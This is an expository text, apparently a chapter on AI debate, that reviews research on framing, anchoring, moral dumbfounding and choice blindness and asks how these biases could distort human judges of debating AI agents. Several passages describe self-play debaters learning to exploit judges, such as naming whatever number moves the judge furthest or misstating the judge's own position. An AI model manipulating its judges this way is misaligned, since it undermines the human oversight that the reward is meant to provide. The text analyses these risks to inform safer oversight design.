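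But Bob will only correct a frame that hurts him. If both sides describe the policy in terms of lives lost, perhaps because both have learned that judges respond strongly to deaths, neither has a reason to mention the survivors. The debaters also don't usually choose the question. "Should the city ban private cars from its centre?" and "Should the city open its centre to people on foot?" could describe the same proposal, and if both debaters accept the wording they are given, it can still influence the judge. Competition doesn't remove order effects either, since someone has to describe the matter first, and it rewards the side with the more persuasive frame whether or not that side is right.

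### Whether the effect is a mistake

People who learn that their preferences depend on wording usually want to remove the inconsistency, and sometimes this is easy. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two choices at the same time. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students (73%) chose the sure gain and the gamble on the loss, while only 3% chose the gamble on the gain and the sure loss.

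The popular pair adds up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair adds up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When a separate group of 86 students saw the totals, all chose the better pair.

Comparing the two versions of the disease problem doesn't help in the same way, because neither programme is better in every outcome. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that it is not obvious which preference a person should abandon. They compared framing to looking at mountains, whose relative heights seem to change as the viewer moves. A walker can look up the true heights, but there is nowhere to look up how saving 200 lives for certain compares with a chance of saving 600. The people in the 2015 survey who moved towards an even split after seeing the opposite wording may have been torn between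 the two descriptions.

Tversky and Kahneman did not think reversals were necessarily irrational. Looking for every possible description of a problem may not be worth the effort. Wording can also affect how people experience an outcome. If a surcharge annoys drivers more than a missed discount does, a city has a good reason to prefer the discount.

A more direct challenge is that the two versions mean different things to readers. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that people understand "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If so, programme A is better than the gamble, which saves 200 on average. "400 people will die" then means at least 400, which makes C worse than the gamble. The risky options can't be read this way, since nobody can save more than all 600 people. A reader who prefers A in one version and D in the other is therefore choosing well both times. In Mandel's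 experiments, the framing effect disappeared when he specified that the numbers were exact, and returned when he wrote "at least".

His results show that part of the effect may come from ordinary conversational understanding, but Chick, Reyna and Corbin reported in 2016 that the effect persisted after they had removed the ambiguity. McDonald and colleagues reply that critics have to show case by case that two frames convey different information, and that judgments which shift between truly equivalent frames would still be unreliable. Given this dispute, a developer could take the simple precaution of having debaters state both halves of any such figure, as in "exactly 200 will live and exactly 400 will die".

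A speaker's choice of words can be informative even when the facts are the same. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" has some reason to guess that someone drank from it. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, who studied this, call it *information leakage*. A judge shouldn't rely on it in a debate, because a debater uses whichever words seem most likely to win.

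The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects even in people who know that the descriptions refer to the same thing. His example is Agamemnon, who can sail for Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter. Agamemnon would rather follow the will of the goddess Artemis than fail his ships and his people, and he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. But following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks Agamemnon need not be confused, because each description draws attention to something that matters, and no single description covers both.

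This defence works well for the car ban. Someone can like "giving the street back to children" and dislike "stopping a carer from driving to her patients" while knowing that one rule would do both, and she would be a worse judge if she had only one of these reactions. The defence works less well for the disease problem, where both wordings concern the same good, human lives. It also explains why a person may feel pulled in two directions, but it doesn't justify letting her final verdict depend on which description she happened to hear, because if both considerations matter, she needs to weigh both.

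### How many judgments wording can change

The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued in 2016, from the differences between groups that had read different versions, that roughly 80% of people's moral intuitions would not change with the frame. This matters for moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without any supporting argument, because such judgments need to come from a reliable process.

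McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups doesn't show how likely a randomly chosen person is to change her mind. As with order gaps, shifts in opposite directions cancel, so the 80% inferred from a 20-point gap is the largest share of judgments that could be stable. The two sides disagree less about the size of the gap, since the uncorrected average in McDonald and colleagues' meta-analysis corresponds to about 22 points.

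A 20-point gap is also limited evidence of error. If 20 people in 100 would answer differently under two equivalent wordings, each of them is wrong under at least one. If half of all people read each version, framing causes at least 10 wrong answers in 100. The process could still get 90% right, but the gap is no evidence that it does, because people can also give the same wrong answer under both wordings.

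The philosopher Joshua May has also argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute his estimates and add that even effects this small would be a problem. How much unreliability people can tolerate depends on the consequences of a mistake, a point also made in the 2021 meta-analysis. A mistake matters in debate training, where the verdict determines which agent gets the reward, but not in a survey about an imaginary disease.

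Wording may also change a larger share of verdicts in debate than it does on average across many survey questions. A small push changes a verdict only when the judge is close to undecided, and developers will want to use debate mostly on questions that leave people undecided.

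## Anchoring on a first number

A city that adopts the car ban must also set a fine for drivers who ignore it. Many moral and policy questions likewise require a number, such as a prison term, a tax rate or a sum of compensation. Most people can say whether an offence is serious, but few can say how many euros or months it deserves, so a number mentioned early can strongly influence their answer.

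### The wheel of fortune

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the classic demonstration of anchoring. Participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose number was 10, and 45 in the group whose number was 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

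We can measure the effect of the anchors by dividing the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors: (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) ≈ 0.36. A value of 0 would mean that the wheel had no effect on the estimates, and a value of 1 that the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute anchoring to *insufficient adjustment*, in which people start from the number, move towards a more plausible value and stop too soon. The same thing happens when people produce the starting value themselves. High-school students had five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written from 1 up to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, which would produce this order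 effect because the descending version gave them a higher starting value.

Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed another account, *selective accessibility*, in 1997. To decide whether the share of African countries could be 65%, a person looks for facts that would make it true, such as how many countries Africa has. Those facts are still on her mind when she makes her own estimate. In one of their experiments, people compared the height of the Brandenburg Gate with a high or low number. The number strongly affected their estimates of its height but had much less effect on their estimates of its width, though a number acting alone should have affected both.

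If a judge in a debate is anchored because she stops adjusting too soon, she should keep adjusting after she reaches a plausible figure. If she is anchored because she mostly recalls facts that fit the anchor, thinking longer about those facts won't help, and she needs reasons against the anchor, which a later section covers.

The evidence doesn't settle which account is right. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor. But selective accessibility implies that anchors should have a stronger effect when people explicitly compare them with the quantity in question. The meta-analysis *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) found no reliable difference between studies that asked for such a comparison and studies that didn't.

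Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon's *scale distortion* theory (2012) suggests that an anchor changes how people use the response scale but not their beliefs. On this theory, two people may think an offence equally bad even though one proposes a fine of €400 after hearing €1,000 and the other proposes €150 after hearing €100. Bystranowski and colleagues suspect that selective accessibility and scale distortion each explain part of the effect.

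### Sentences that follow the dice

In 1998 Kahneman and two colleagues proposed that jurors mostly agree on how outrageous a defendant's conduct was and how severely to punish it, but vary widely when they convert these judgments into dollar amounts. Anchors can have the most influence at this last step. Researchers have found that anchors affect professionals too.

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, ran three studies in which 42, 39 and 52 legal professionals considered a sentencing demand before giving their own sentence. In one study the demand came from an irrelevant source, and in another the researchers told participants that chance had determined it.

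In the remaining study, participants read about a shoplifter and then threw the dice themselves. The dice were loaded to total either 3 or 9. Participants said whether the sentence should be higher or lower than that number of months, and then set one. Those who threw a 9 gave 7.8 months on average, and those who threw a 3 gave 5.3. The effect sizes (d) in the three studies were 0.83, 0.71 and 0.80, all large or nearly so. The dice study had only 52 participants, though, so the 95% interval for its effect size is wide, from about 0.2 to 1.4.

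Mussweiler, Englich and Strack's *Anchoring effect* describes a similar study in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered his demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered a demand of 12 months. This difference is about a third of the gap between the demands, much like the result with the wheel.

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 legal studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. The average effect size (d) was 0.91 between groups given high and low anchors, and 0.58 between groups given an anchor and groups given none. Correcting for unpublished studies reduced these to 0.62 and 0.40, which are still medium-sized effects. Professionals were slightly less susceptible than laypeople in both comparisons, but chance could explain the difference. The philosophers in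 the trolley studies had a similarly small and uncertain advantage.

The type of anchor seemed to matter more. Compared with no anchor, a plaintiff's demand for damages had an average effect of 0.82 and a defendant's counteroffer had 0.24, though the second figure comes from only four results. Legal limits on damages also acted as anchors (0.99, from five results), so a cap meant to hold awards down may raise those that would have been far below it. Anchors of moderate size had the largest effects, so a plaintiff gains by asking for a lot but probably gains less by asking for an extreme amount.

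These results suggest that whoever names a number first has an advantage. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack argued in 2005 that speaking last in court can put the defence at a hidden disadvantage, because defence lawyers adjust their own demand towards the prosecutor's. But *Combined anchoring* (2021), a preregistered experiment with 475 German law students, many more participants than in any of the dice experiments, found that both sides' recommendations influenced the sentence and that their order made no difference. The data fitted best with the idea that each recommendation influenced different people. If so, an average sentence halfway between the two demands may look like a compromise even though few of the individual sentences were compromises.

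### Orderly prices on an arbitrary base

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) showed that anchored answers can look perfectly orderly. This makes anchors more damaging than if they only made answers erratic, which a developer could notice. Ariely and colleagues showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Each student had a chance of having to buy a product on the terms they had stated, so they had a reason to answer honestly. The table gives the average maximum price for three of the five groups of students.

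| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students in the highest fifth offered about three times as much as those in the lowest, but both groups valued the keyboard at about twice as much as the trackball and the rare wine at about 1.4 times as much as the average one. More than 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern *coherent arbitrariness* because the relative valuations are orderly but their overall level depends on an arbitrary starting point.

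The products had market prices that the students might have half remembered, so the next experiments used an unpleasant noise. In one, 132 people listened to a 30-second high-pitched sound. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. They then named the smallest payment they would accept for sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. Both groups asked for more for longer sounds, in the same proportions. After nine rounds, in which they heard the sound whenever they had accepted a price, the two groups' prices were no closer together.

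Another experiment, with 90 students, shows how an arbitrary starting number leads to path dependence. Every student first considered an amount taken from their social security number. Half then priced sounds of 100, 300 and 600 seconds, in that order, and the other half priced them in reverse. Both groups priced the 300-second sound second, but students who had just priced the shorter sound asked for $5.56 on average, while those who had just priced the longer one asked for $3.65. Their first prices had been fairly close, $3.78 for 100 seconds and $5.16 for 600, because both groups had started from similar numbers. Students then sensibly asked for more for longer sounds and less for shorter ones, so the two groups' prices ended up far apart.

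Later anchors did not cancel the effect of the first. In an experiment with 44 students, one group considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents for three different sounds, and the other considered the same payments in reverse. Everyone had seen the same three numbers before pricing the last sound, but the students who started with 90 cents and ended with 10 asked for 63 cents, while those who started with 10 and ended with 90 asked for 45. This is a primacy effect, and Ariely and colleagues note that the order would not have mattered if people had treated the anchors as information.

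The anchor did not seem to change how unpleasant people found the noise. When the 90 students ranked it against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, the rankings did not depend on the anchor. This fits the scale distortion account. But the effect isn't confined to money. In a last experiment, 59 people chose between an unpleasant drink and various durations of the noise, after an initial question that mentioned either one minute or three. On average, they accepted 82 seconds of noise after the one-minute question and 162 seconds after the three-minute question.

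### Why consistent answers prove little

Suppose a judge sets a fine for each of several offences, and write each one as

fine = k × seriousness

where seriousness says how bad she thinks the offence is compared with the others, and k is the number of euros she charges per unit. If we test her consistency by comparing one fine with another, k cancels, because the ratio of two fines is just the ratio of their seriousness. A judge who charges €50, €100 and €200 for three offences and one who charges €150, €300 and €600 both pass. Both also satisfy the principle that a punishment should be proportional to the offence. A consistent set of answers is therefore no proof that an independent standard produced it.

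A judge could reach narrow reflective equilibrium with either set of fines. To choose between them, she needs something beyond the fines themselves, such as evidence on how large a fine has to be before drivers obey. Wide reflective equilibrium lets her use such evidence, which may narrow the range of traffic fines considerably. It is harder to say what would narrow the range of years in prison that a murder deserves.

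Agreement between people doesn't show that their valuations are well founded, because they may all have started from the same number. Ariely and colleagues ran auctions in groups of six to eight, in which participants bid for the chance to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Everyone in a group had first considered the same amount, either 10 cents or a dollar. Over nine rounds the bids within each group became more alike, but the gap between the 10-cent groups and the dollar groups did not close. A panel of debate judges who have all heard the same opening number might also converge on a fine without sharing any reason for its size.

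People whose answers shift with an anchor may still have some standard. Ariely and colleagues assume that a buyer has a range of acceptable prices, perhaps $5 to $30 for a bottle of wine, and that the anchor matters when it falls inside the range. On this view, the buyer's standard rules out prices outside the range without determining a single price within it.

### Random numbers and informative ones

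These valuation experiments have not held up as well as the wheel of fortune experiment. In 2014 Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the noise experiments and found a much weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. They also explained why a surprising first result deserves caution. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 surprising hypotheses are true, and that researchers test them all with experiments that detect 80% of the true ones but also give a positive result for 5% of the false ones. The researchers will report 80 real effects and 45 false ones, so only 64% of the reported effects are real. If an independent experiment confirms one of them, the chance that it is real rises to about 97%.

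Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept and found a moderate average effect, smaller than the early studies suggested. The broadest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effect sizes from all kinds of judgment. It puts the average difference between judgments made after high and low anchors at about 0.83 standard deviations, and the effect remained large after corrections for extensive publication bias. But the effect was small or absent for *incidental* anchors, numbers that people happen to see but never compare with the quantity they are judging.

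Anchoring is therefore well established in general, but there is less support for the claim that any stray number can set the price of anything. A social security number probably has less influence on valuations than Ariely and colleagues' table suggests. Anchoring is a greater danger when someone proposes a number as a possible answer, as advocates do.

An advocate's number may reasonably have some influence, since a plaintiff who asks for more may have suffered more, but that can't fully explain the effect of demands on awards. In a 1996 experiment by Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein, higher demands led to higher awards without changing how badly people thought the plaintiff had been hurt. Bystranowski and colleagues pooled comparisons between an anchor and no anchor, and found that irrelevant numbers had nearly as much effect (0.52) as numbers from the parties (0.57). In comparisons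 between high and low anchors, the parties' numbers had a larger effect (1.08 against 0.72), but the difference wasn't reliable.

A debater's number is less informative than a plaintiff's, because an agent rewarded only for winning has no injury to report. Self-play would train it to name whatever figure moves the judge furthest while still sounding credible. If the judge knows this, she should give the number itself almost no weight and look only at the reasons for it. The dice study suggests that the number will still influence her, even if she knows where it came from.

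Swapping the speaking order changes who names the first figure, so it would reveal some anchoring, but it would miss an anchor in the question itself. If a developer asks "Should the fine be €500?", judges in both orders start from €500, and the difference between orders could be zero even if the number has shifted every verdict. To detect that shift, an experimenter has to vary the number in the question as well as the speaking order.

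## Moral judgments people cannot justify and positions they never took

AI debate depends on judges' verdicts responding to arguments. A judge should at least reconsider if an opponent refutes all her reasons, and keep her view if nobody gives her a reason to change it. Psychologists have found exceptions to both. Some people keep a moral judgment after admitting that they can't defend it. Others accept the opposite of their own opinion, and argue for it, because a survey form shows it as their answer.

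### The siblings in the cabin

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed about thirty students at the University of Virginia. In one story, an adult brother and sister on holiday decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a body donated to science. The researchers wrote both stories so that nobody came to harm. For comparison, they included the Heinz dilemma, a standard test of moral reasoning in which a man can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug.

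The interviewer then played devil's advocate. If students mentioned birth defects, he pointed out that the siblings had used contraception. If they thought the siblings would suffer emotionally, he reminded them that the story ruled this out. If they called the act disgusting, he replied that disgust doesn't make something wrong. The share of students who said the siblings had done nothing wrong rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end, an increase of about four people.

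Many of the rest said they couldn't explain their view but just knew the act was wrong. The researchers called this *moral dumbfounding*, the "stubborn and puzzled maintenance" of a judgment without supporting reasons. Some students weren't puzzled and calmly said they had no explanation. Haidt described them as "comfortably dumbfounded" in an interview with Sommers (2005).

Critics and supporters often quote the remaining 68% as the rate of dumbfounding, but it includes everyone who still condemned the siblings, whether or not they could still give a reason. The study had no criterion for who counted as dumbfounded. It was also never peer-reviewed, although it became some of the best-known evidence in moral psychology.

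It owes much of its fame to Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*. Haidt argues that people usually judge by a quick feeling of approval or disapproval, and that moral reasoning is "usually a post hoc construction, generated after a judgment has been reached". The siblings story seems to fit this view, since refuting a reason should have little effect on a judgment that never depended on it. In Haidt's model, other people's arguments can still change a judgment, mainly by prompting a new intuition in the listener.

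There are other explanations for quick judgments that people cannot justify. Fine argues in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* that reasoning sometimes interrupts an automatic judgment, and that automatic judgments may be the product of earlier reasoning. Someone who thought hard about a question ten years ago may remember her conclusion but not how she reached it, much like the philosophers in Rini's defence of expertise. Hindriks (2015), another critic, notes that Haidt makes an exception for philosophers as one of the few groups that reason well. The trolley studies suggest that this exception is narrow, because philosophers' judgments were hardly steadier than those of other academics.

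### What people said and what they believed

A student who condemns the siblings "for no reason" may not believe the story. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable the story's claims were, from 0 to 100. The students found it easy to believe that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but hard to believe that the relationship would not suffer (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for anyone (20). Every student rated at least one claim 40 or lower.

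Royzman and colleagues then ran a version of the original interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 condemned the siblings. These students chose their reasons from a list of possible harms and could add their own. The interviewer then listed the precautions the siblings had taken and concluded that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 19 students who heard this changed their verdict, but 17 dropped at least one reason. In all, 15 students picked a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong, including two who had picked it earlier.

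After finding what looked like a high rate of dumbfounding, the researchers asked the students whether they could believe that the siblings' act would have no bad consequences. All 21 who had condemned it said no. Seventeen students had given up reasons they still believed, and when the researchers pointed this out, all of them agreed that they should not have done so. Most said that they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible. The interview had changed what they were willing to say but had hardly changed their beliefs.

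The students dropped some reasons that the rebuttal did not refute. "It could have harmed them" and "incest is wrong in itself" can both be true even if no harm followed. Yet seven of the ten students who had cited a moral rule later said they had no strong reason. They seem to have taken the interviewer's emphasis on harm to mean that rules didn't count.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason. They surveyed 53 students about the story, and four weeks later asked about their beliefs. Only 14 both accepted that the siblings' act was harmless and agreed that breaking a moral norm for enjoyment is wrong only if it hurts someone. Four of these 14 had nevertheless condemned the act, and the researchers interviewed them:

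- One changed her verdict on the siblings.
- One gave up the principle that only harm makes such acts wrong.
- One explained that he had been reporting what society thinks, not his own opinion.
- One saw the contradiction and would not or could not resolve it.

Royzman and colleagues count the last student as 1 in 53, or 1.9%, which they say does not differ reliably from zero. But 39 of the 53 had a reason to condemn the act, so by this definition they could not have been dumbfounded. Among the other 14, the rate is 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 34%, so the data cannot establish that dumbfounding is as rare as the 1.9% figure implies.

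Of the 14 students without a reason, 4 (29%) condemned the siblings, compared with about 32 (82%) of the other 39. Beliefs about harm and rules were therefore closely associated with the verdicts. However, the influence may run in both directions. Kurt Gray and colleagues found in 2014 that people tend to infer harm when they see something as wrong, so some students may have doubted the happy ending because they had already condemned the act. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that a belief still gives someone a reason, wherever it came from. Their reply supports the claim that the students had reasons, but it doesn't show that those reasons led to their judgments, which is what Haidt disputes.

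### Condemning the risk

Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, propose that people judge the siblings in the incest vignette by the risk they took, just as most people think a drunk driver who gets home safely did wrong even though he harmed nobody. An interviewer's reply that no harm was done does not answer this objection, because the siblings could not have known how things would turn out.

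In their first experiment, 238 people read a milder version of the story, about first cousins, and the story of the woman in the lab. Those who thought harm had been more likely also judged the act more severely, with a correlation of 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for the lab (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Two more experiments added ratings of disgust and other emotions and used six stories in all. Perceived risk again correlated with condemnation in every story, but disgust correlated with it more strongly in five of the six. These correlations therefore don't favour risk over disgust as an explanation.

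The last experiment, with 636 people, tested whether thinking about risk changes judgments. Half read three ways the act could have caused harm, such as the contraception failing. The other half read three harmless ways events could have gone differently, such as the cousins being in Switzerland. On a scale from 1 to 7, reading about possible harms raised the average wrongness rating from 4.57 to 5.04 for the cousins' act (d = 0.23) and from 6.11 to 6.46 for the lab worker's (d = 0.29).

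Stanley and colleagues conclude that many people are sensitive to at least one reason, and the experiment supports that modest claim. It can't show that risk explains most of the condemnation, because people who weren't reminded of any danger already gave the lab worker's act an average rating above 6. They may, however, have thought of the dangers themselves.

The wording of the question may also make it harder for people to justify their judgments. Uhlmann and Zhu found more dumbfounding when people had to justify their judgment of a harmless but offensive act than of a harmful one. People were much less likely to be dumbfounded when they had to justify their judgment of the person who committed the offensive act. Someone who says that the lab worker's behaviour reveals something disturbing about her character has given a reason, but it doesn't answer whether the act was wrong.

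### Stricter measures and wider samples

Cillian McHugh and his colleagues have defended dumbfounding while agreeing that the original evidence was thin. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) settled on two responses that an experimenter could count: admitting to having no reason, and offering only an *unsupported declaration* such as "it's just wrong".

Researchers interviewed people about four stories. In 17% of responses, people admitted having no reason for their judgment, and in 9% they made an unsupported declaration such as "it's just wrong." In a later computer task, people could select a declaration from a list, and very many did. Because selecting one is an easy way to finish a questionnaire, the researchers replaced it with an admission of having no reason, and a smaller share of people chose that.

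| Study | What counted as dumbfounding | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Björklund and colleagues | Still condemning the siblings after the interview | 68% |
| Royzman and colleagues, interviews | Choosing the statement about having no strong reason | 54% (15 of 28) |
| Royzman and colleagues, surveys | Condemning the siblings, holding no belief that supports this, and not resolving the conflict | 2% (1 of 53) |
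| McHugh and colleagues, students | Admitting to having no reason | 20% |
| McHugh and colleagues, online sample | Admitting to having no reason | 16% |
| McHugh and colleagues, both samples | The same, plus unsupported declarations in written answers | 32% and 24% |

The figures that include unsupported declarations are probably too high. In Royzman and colleagues' interviews, six students began with statements like "it's immoral", and all six meant that the act broke a moral rule. Even the 16% and 20% figures may include people who had a reason but thought the rebuttals had ruled it out. The survey figure of 2% is probably too low, because it excludes anyone who endorsed a reason when a researcher supplied one.

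McHugh and three colleagues made this objection in *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), arguing that agreeing with a reason on a list doesn't show that a judgment rests on it. They stopped counting a person as dumbfounded only if she had both endorsed a reason and mentioned it unprompted. In later studies, she also had to apply it consistently elsewhere. By this standard, someone who condemns the siblings for endangering their relationship should also have doubts about siblings who start a risky business together. Few people passed all the tests, so the researchers still found dumbfounding. But consistency is a demanding test, because people apply most of their principles unevenly, including ones that clearly affect what they do.

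Nearly all this evidence came from Western participants, many of them American students. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found dumbfounding in all three of their samples, which came from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. The story that produced the most dumbfounding was the woman in the lab for the Chinese participants and a trolley problem for the other two groups. In Western samples it is usually the siblings. Somebody dies in a trolley problem whatever happens, so a lack of harm can't explain why people are left without a reason there. The measure seems to detect a more general difficulty in justifying judgments, which would make it less relevant to Haidt's argument about harmless taboos and more relevant to debates on hard questions.

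In his lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill offers another defense of the original study. The study's prediction was that harmless taboos would produce more dumbfounding than dilemmas involving harm, and Royzman and colleagues did not test that comparison because they used only one story. The notes also describe a follow-up in which Haidt and Björklund gave half their participants an attention task during the interview. The distracted participants were dumbfounded more often, but their verdicts did not change and they were no harder to persuade. If that result is reliable, finding a reason takes effort that reaching the verdict does not. Later experiments by McHugh's group suggest that distraction generally makes it harder to give reasons, but they found no clear effect for the siblings story.

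### Defending the opposite answer

People in these interviews couldn't find a reason for their judgments. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues have studied people who readily give reasons for a choice they never made. In 2005 they asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap, and many explained what they liked about the face they had rejected. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, others have since found it in consumer choices, political preferences and reports of psychiatric symptoms.

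Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the veil of morality*, applied the trick to moral opinions. They gave 160 people a paper survey on a clipboard and asked how far they agreed with twelve statements. Some were general principles and others concerned issues in the news, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. As people turned the page, a strip of paper carrying two of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath. Their ratings stayed in place, so someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

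The researchers then asked people to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals. Many argued coherently and unequivocally for the opposite of the view they had recorded minutes earlier.

This is clearer evidence than dumbfounding that people can produce reasons after the fact, because a reason can't have caused an answer the person never gave. It doesn't show that all reasons are produced this way. Some people may have concluded that they had misread the question the first time, which is sensible when the form has their own handwriting on it. Others may have been too polite to object, as some of Royzman and colleagues' students were. Many people can also see the force of both sides on a question like surveillance, and can make a good case for one without believing it.

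Follow-up experiments tested whether the altered answers affect what people think later. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, Hall and colleagues altered voters' answers on issues that divided the two main coalitions, so that their totals put them in the opposite camp. Voters detected at most 22% of the changes, and 92% accepted the altered total as their own. Afterwards, up to 48% were willing to consider switching coalition, which is a much smaller step than voting for the other one.

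In *False beliefs and confabulation can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes* (2018), Thomas Strandberg and colleagues describe two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, in which they secretly reversed some answers to political questions. One group only had to confirm its answers, while the other also had to give arguments for them. In the first experiment, people corrected about half of the reversals. Attitudes shifted towards the false answers in both groups, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among the people who had given arguments. Politeness towards an experimenter is a poor explanation for why defending a false answer made the later shift larger, though it could explain why someone lets the answer pass.

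People who scored higher on analytical skill caught more of the reversals, but people who were more involved in politics did not. Interest in the subject therefore seems to give little protection, as with the philosophers who claimed expertise in the trolley problem.

*Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* reports an experiment that tried to connect choice blindness with Haidt's model. Participants judged whether various behaviours were wrong, and later reread some of the descriptions and were shown the opposite of their original answers. Half saw the false answer while rereading, and half saw it only afterwards. If reading a description produces a fresh intuition, the second group should reject the false answer more often. The experiment found no difference. One null result doesn't refute Haidt's model, but it gives no support to the idea that people's intuitions reliably help them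 notice a false report of their view.

### Asking a judge to follow the better argument

Rebuttals changed few verdicts in the dumbfounding interviews, but verdicts in the choice-blindness experiments changed without anyone arguing against them. These results raise opposite worries about a debate judge. The topics may partly explain the difference, since someone who condemns incest would presumably notice a form that showed her approving of it. In other experiments, covered in the next section, arguments do change people's minds.

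Suppose Alice answers every objection a judge has raised to the car ban, and the judge still opposes it. If the judge votes by her own opinion, the arguments don't affect the reward, and over many debates the agents learn to repeat judges' existing opinions. If she follows an instruction to choose the better argument, she votes for Alice without believing her. The reward then measures who argued better, and the trained system may recommend a ban that the judge would reject if asked her opinion.

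Neither policy is right in every case, because her resistance may or may not be reasonable. She may doubt Alice's claim that no shop will lose money, just as the students doubted that the siblings' relationship would survive. She may object to the risk to shopkeepers, which Alice can't remove by showing that shops in another town did well. Or she may have no reason at all. A developer can separate these cases to some extent by asking which of Alice's factual claims she believes. Royzman and colleagues checked this with only two questions. Her stated reasons are less useful, because in their interviews the average number of harms students cited fell from about two to 0.3 while their beliefs stayed much the same.

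Choice blindness matters most when a debater describes the judge's own position to her. If Alice says "you have already accepted that the air will be cleaner", the judge may go along with it even if she never did, and think of reasons for having accepted it. Bob has an incentive to object, but he can only do so if he knows what the judge thinks. If the developer asks for her opinion after each speech, an error in recording it could have a similar effect, and the debaters would not see the error.

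Developers may also want judges to explain their verdicts in writing, to discourage careless decisions. But a judge can explain a verdict fluently even if she did not reach it for the reasons she gives. Strandberg and colleagues' results suggest that if her verdict is recorded incorrectly, explaining the recorded verdict in writing could lead her to believe it.

The same problem can affect longer reflection. If someone working towards reflective equilibrium is mistaken about which judgments she held, she may revise her principles to support a position she never took. Her resulting views could still be coherent, and she would be able to defend them.

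## What reflection and argument do to moral judgments

A person's reflective verdict should depend on their reasons, not on the day they give it. Experimenters can test whether ordinary moral judgments meet this standard by asking the same question again after a week, a few minutes of thought or a list of reasons.

### The same question a week later

Most people expect moral opinions to be steadier than tastes. Someone who condemns capital punishment on Monday and accepts it on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between, seems inconsistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, found only one earlier study that had directly tested whether people meet this expectation. Helzer and colleagues (2017) had people judge five life-and-death dilemmas twice, at least eight days apart, and found a correlation of 0.66 between their average answers. Questionnaires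 about moral reasoning and principles have produced correlations between 0.44 and 0.82.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted how many people changed their minds, which a correlation doesn't show. They gave 288 people six dilemmas and asked, for each one, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save others. People answered on a scale from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 for neither. Six to eight days later, the same people rated the dilemmas again, with new names for the characters. Each person read the dilemmas in the same order both times, so a different order can't explain the changes.

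| Proposed action | Changed their rating | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a patient and give his organs to five others | 30% | 8% |
| Push a man off a footbridge to stop a railway car | 48% | 10% |
| Smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find a hiding group | 51% | 12% |
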